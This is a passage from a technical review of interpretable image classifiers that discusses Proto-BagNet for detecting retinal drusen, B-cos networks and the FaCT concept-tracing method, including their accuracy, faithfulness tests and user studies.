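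Djoumessi, Bah and colleagues (2024), in *This actually looks like that*, combined a BagNet with ProtoPNet's prototypes. Their Proto-BagNet detects drusen, small fatty deposits under the retina, in cross-sectional scans of the eye. Each scan is 496 by 496 pixels, and each feature vector depends on a 33 by 33 patch, less than half a per cent of the image. The network compares every feature vector with ten prototypes, five for diseased eyes and five for healthy ones. It averages the five highest similarities for each prototype, and each prototype counts only towards its own class.

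One additional loss keeps the prototypes' similarity maps sparse, and a second rewards distance between prototypes. Without the second loss, several prototypes were duplicates, often taken from the same training image.

Proto-BagNet solves the problem of highlights that are much smaller than the region the network used. A ProtoPNet with a ResNet-50 backbone had a receptive field 427 pixels wide, so an accurate box around its evidence covered most of the retina. Proto-BagNet's boxes are the size of the patch. The researchers also had to drop ProtoPNet's method of drawing a box around the highest 5% of similarity values. Even for Proto-BagNet, that box enclosed the entire retina, because the matching patches were scattered across the scan.

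#### What the smaller patches cost

Djoumessi and colleagues trained four networks on the same task and tested them on 250 healthy scans and 248 with drusen. The last column is calculated from the recall they report.

| Network | Test accuracy | Scans with drusen missed |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 99.4% | 2 |
| BagNet without prototypes | 98.8% | 6 |
| ProtoPNet with ResNet-50 | 99.8% | 1 |
| Proto-BagNet | 96.8% | 15 |

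The researchers describe Proto-BagNet's performance as comparable to the others, but missing 15 diseased eyes instead of one or two would matter in a clinic. The small patches probably aren't the main reason for the extra misses, since a BagNet without prototypes missed only six. The researchers suggest that some of the other changes, including the sparsity and distance losses, trade off against accuracy.

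The highlighted patches usually made medical sense. An ophthalmologist marked the drusen in 40 test scans, and 84% of the patches that best matched the disease prototypes contained at least one. The ophthalmologist could also describe each disease prototype from the patch alone, for example as "typical drusen" or two drusen in transformation.

To test faithfulness, the researchers covered everything in each scan except the patches that best matched the prototypes. The network separated diseased from healthy scans almost exactly as well as before, with AUCs of 0.9918 and 0.9916. The architecture nearly guarantees this result, because a visible patch keeps its similarity score. The prediction can change only if a partly or fully covered area matches a prototype better than the original patches did.

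Covering the patches that matched a disease prototype lowered the predicted probability of drusen by 0.42 on average, which shows that the prediction depended on those patches. In healthy scans, covering the patches that matched a healthy prototype raised the probability of drusen by 0.27.

Drusen are unusually well suited to small patches because a whole deposit fits inside one. A 33-pixel patch could not show the overall shape of an organ or the distance between two structures. Djoumessi and colleagues recommend adapting the patch size to the task. Even when the network is accurate, its maps may be hard to interpret. *Is Texture Predictive for Age and Sex in Brain MRI?* (2019) reports that BagNets predicted people's age and sex from brain scans about as well as a network with larger patches, but that their local predictions did not seem as interpretable as those for Brendel and Bethge's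 photographs.

A concept head with a small receptive field can still use proxy evidence, such as a patch on the bird's head for a tail concept, but the highlight would show this to the user.

### Contributions that add up from the pixels to the class

FaCT (Faithful Concept Traces) keeps a large receptive field and calculates what each pixel in it contributed. It relies on B-cos layers, which Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023) describe in *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*. A B-cos layer replaces the usual weighted sum with

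$$\text{B-cos}(x;w)=\hat w^\top x\;|\cos(x,\hat w)|^{B-1},$$

where $\hat w$ is the weight vector scaled to length 1 and $B$ is a fixed number, usually greater than 1. The layer weakens its response when the input and the weights point in different directions. With $B=2$, the stripe filter $(0,1)$ turns the four vectors of the small feature map into $[0,\,0.71,\,2,\,1]$, whereas the ordinary filter gives $[0,1,2,1]$. Only the mixed vector $(1,1)$ gets a lower score, because it points 45 degrees away from the filter.

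For any particular input, the cosine is just a number that rescales the weights. At $(1,1)$, the layer multiplies the input by the weights $(0,\,0.71)$. The whole network is therefore a chain of matrix multiplications, and the matrices combine into one:

$$y=\tilde W_L\cdots\tilde W_2\,\tilde W_1\,x=\tilde W(x)\,x.$$

The combined matrix $\tilde W(x)$ is different for every image. Its row for a class contains a weight for each pixel value, and multiplying each weight by its pixel value gives contributions that add up to the class score. The sum is exact only if no layer adds a constant, so Böhle and colleagues removed the constants.

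An ordinary ReLU network also acts as a linear map for any given image, because each ReLU multiplies its input by either 1 or 0. Böhle and colleagues point out that people generally can't make sense of the resulting maps, which also leave out the constants. The main advantage of B-cos networks is that their exact maps are easier to read. A B-cos unit responds most strongly when its weights point in the same direction as the input, so training pushes the weights to resemble the patterns they detect.

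B-cos networks are only slightly less accurate than ordinary ones. On ImageNet, a B-cos ResNet-50 reached 75.9%, 0.2 points below the ordinary network, and a B-cos DenseNet-121 reached 73.6%, 0.8 points below. With longer training, the earlier version in *B-cos Networks* (2022) reached 74.4% with a DenseNet-121, matching the ordinary network.

#### Adding concepts to the chain

A B-cos map shows where the evidence is but not which concepts the network used. To add the concepts, *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) inserts a sparse autoencoder at one layer of a trained B-cos network, leaving the network's weights unchanged. At each location of that layer's feature map, the encoder computes the values of 8,192 or 16,384 concepts and keeps only the largest, usually 16 or 32. The decoder rebuilds the feature vector from these values, and the remaining layers receive the rebuilt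 vector in place of the original.

Because of this replacement, the classifier loses whatever the autoencoder fails to rebuild. The image can affect the predicted class only through the concept maps.

Write $m_k(u)$ for the value of concept $k$ at location $u$. The decoder is linear, and for a given image so is everything after it, so the class score is

$$y^c=\sum_k\Big(\sum_u \tilde w^c_k(u)\,m_k(u)\Big).$$

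The bracketed term is the contribution of concept $k$. Suppose the yellow map is $[3,1,0,0]$, the stripes map is $[0,1,2,1]$, and the later layers amount to the weights $[0.5,0.2,0,0]$ for yellow and $[0,-0.5,-0.25,0]$ for stripes on this image. Yellow contributes $1.5+0.2=1.7$, stripes contribute $-0.5-0.5=-1$, and the class score is 0.7. With mean pooling and a linear classifier, each concept would have the same weight at all locations and in all images.

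The layers before the autoencoder work in the same way. The encoder has no constants, and selecting the largest values only multiplies each value by 1 or 0. The total activation of a concept is therefore a sum over the pixels $p$:

$$\sum_u m_k(u)=\sum_p \tilde w_k(p)^\top x_p.$$

This sum gives a heatmap at the full resolution of the photograph. It needs no enlargement, and it includes distant pixels if they contributed.

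FaCT's accuracy on ImageNet was less than 3% below that of the original B-cos network, whether the backbone was a ResNet-50, a DenseNet-121 or a vision transformer. On CUB, with a ResNet-34, the drop was less than 1%. The autoencoder added little computing time, raising the time a DenseNet-121 took to process 50,000 images from 104 seconds to at most 112.

#### Testing the concepts

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues tested the contributions by deleting concepts one by one, from most to least important, and recording how fast the class score and the overall accuracy fell. They compared FaCT's ranking with those from two older importance measures, one based on gradients and one, called Sobol indices, based on many random deletions. Deleting concepts in FaCT's order produced the sharpest falls on both the DenseNet-121 and the ResNet-50, especially in earlier layers. They report no such test for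 the transformer.

The comparison with Sobol indices was somewhat uneven. There were so many concepts that the researchers could run only 4 sampling designs, compared with the 32 that CRAFT uses, which probably made the Sobol estimates noisier. Even with 4 designs, the estimates took over 32,000 passes through the network for each image, far more computation than the exact sum needs.

FaCT also introduces a measure of whether a concept responds to the same thing in different images. It uses DINOv2, a separate vision model, to compute features for each image and averages them over the pixels that activated the concept. The concept's score is the similarity of these averages across images, minus the similarity for a random concept. In the last block of the ResNet-50, FaCT's concepts scored 0.37 on average and the channels of the original B-cos network scored 0.09. FaCT's concepts were also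 more consistent than the original channels in the vision transformer.

The measure estimates similarity with another network instead of human judgement, so it needs to be checked against people's ratings. In the user study, the concept rankings of all 38 participants correlated positively with the measure, and for 20 of them the correlation was above 0.7.

The participants looked at the ten images that most strongly activated a concept and rated how interpretable it was from 1 to 5. They rated FaCT's concepts as much more interpretable than the channels of the B-cos network. The study used only the DenseNet-121 and measured whether people thought a concept had a clear meaning, not whether they agreed on what that meaning was.

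Some participants saw the images with the pixel maps and others saw them without. For early layers, the maps raised ratings by about half a point on average. The largest increases, according to Parchami-Araghi and colleagues' slides, were from 2.0 to 5.0 for one concept and from 1.8 to 4.3 for another. But the chart of this comparison includes only concepts that scored 2.5 or less without the maps. Concepts selected for a low score in one group would tend to score higher in another by chance, so the maps may have helped less than the chart shows.

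### Is an exact sum enough?

An input's exact contribution can differ from the effect of removing it. A B-cos layer with the filter $(0,1)$ and $B=2$ gives 0.71 for the input $(1,1)$. The effective weights are $(0,\,0.71)$, so the first number contributes 0 and the second contributes 0.71. But if the first number changes to 0, the output rises to 1. The first number had been lowering the output by turning the input away from the filter, an effect that the sum of contributions doesn't show.

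The same can happen with concepts in FaCT, because deleting one changes the effective weights of the others. But in a bottleneck with a linear classifier, removing a concept changes the score by exactly its contribution. The exact sum did not guarantee the results of FaCT's deletion tests, so those tests are real evidence.

The percentage next to a concept is its contribution to the class, while the heatmap shows what activated the concept, so the two may not match exactly. If a picture contained two wheels and the later layers gave weight to only one, the heatmap could still highlight both. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also derive a heatmap for the contribution, but they found no visible difference in their experiments and display the simpler activation heatmap.

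A bigger problem is that a concept's contribution can be large and exactly measured without telling a user why a particular image got its class. In early layers, a few concepts were active in every image, and deleting them made accuracy collapse. The researchers suspect that these concepts represent the average feature vector, which the autoencoder needs for every reconstruction because it has no constant terms. When the researchers protected these concepts, deleting the others in FaCT's order still produced the sharpest falls.

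A concept's name doesn't affect its contribution, but the name can be wrong even when the concept looks sensible. In one example, the network mistook a basketball picture for volleyball. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues identified several concepts that had contributed to both classes, including a ball, jerseys, people in sports shirts, and limbs, which helps explain the mistake. But an automatic naming tool called the shirts "rugby" and the limbs "flexible", even though they had picked the best of its top three suggestions for each concept.

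The researchers acknowledge that a faithful explanation isn't necessarily interpretable, and that users gave some of FaCT's concepts low ratings. They write that it is an open question whether a network without such concepts could be equally accurate.

### The same fault under each repair

Of the three repairs, only EA-CBM would try to correct the bottleneck that located a "grey forehead" on a bird's belly. If foreheads were marked in some of the training pictures, its losses would push both the map and the score towards the forehead. But if the correction failed for a particular bird, the user might not notice, because a transformer's map can peak on the forehead while the score still depends on the belly.

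A concept head on a BagNet could still use the belly for "grey forehead", since a small receptive field doesn't favour the forehead. But the highlight would then be on the belly, so the user could see the mistake. FaCT's pixel map would also show it. FaCT doesn't start with a concept called "grey forehead", and someone who looked at the images where the concept is strongest might correctly name it "grey belly". This makes a false name less likely, but a birdwatcher can't count on finding the forehead's colour in the list of concepts.

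EA-CBM's losses and small patches could work well together. If each feature vector depended only on a 33-pixel patch, a map confined to the forehead would guarantee that the score depended on little beyond the forehead, and the region losses would keep the map off the belly. None of the three papers tries this combination. It could reduce accuracy on birds, because switching to a BagNet greatly reduced the species accuracy of the concept scores in Saralajew and colleagues' audit.
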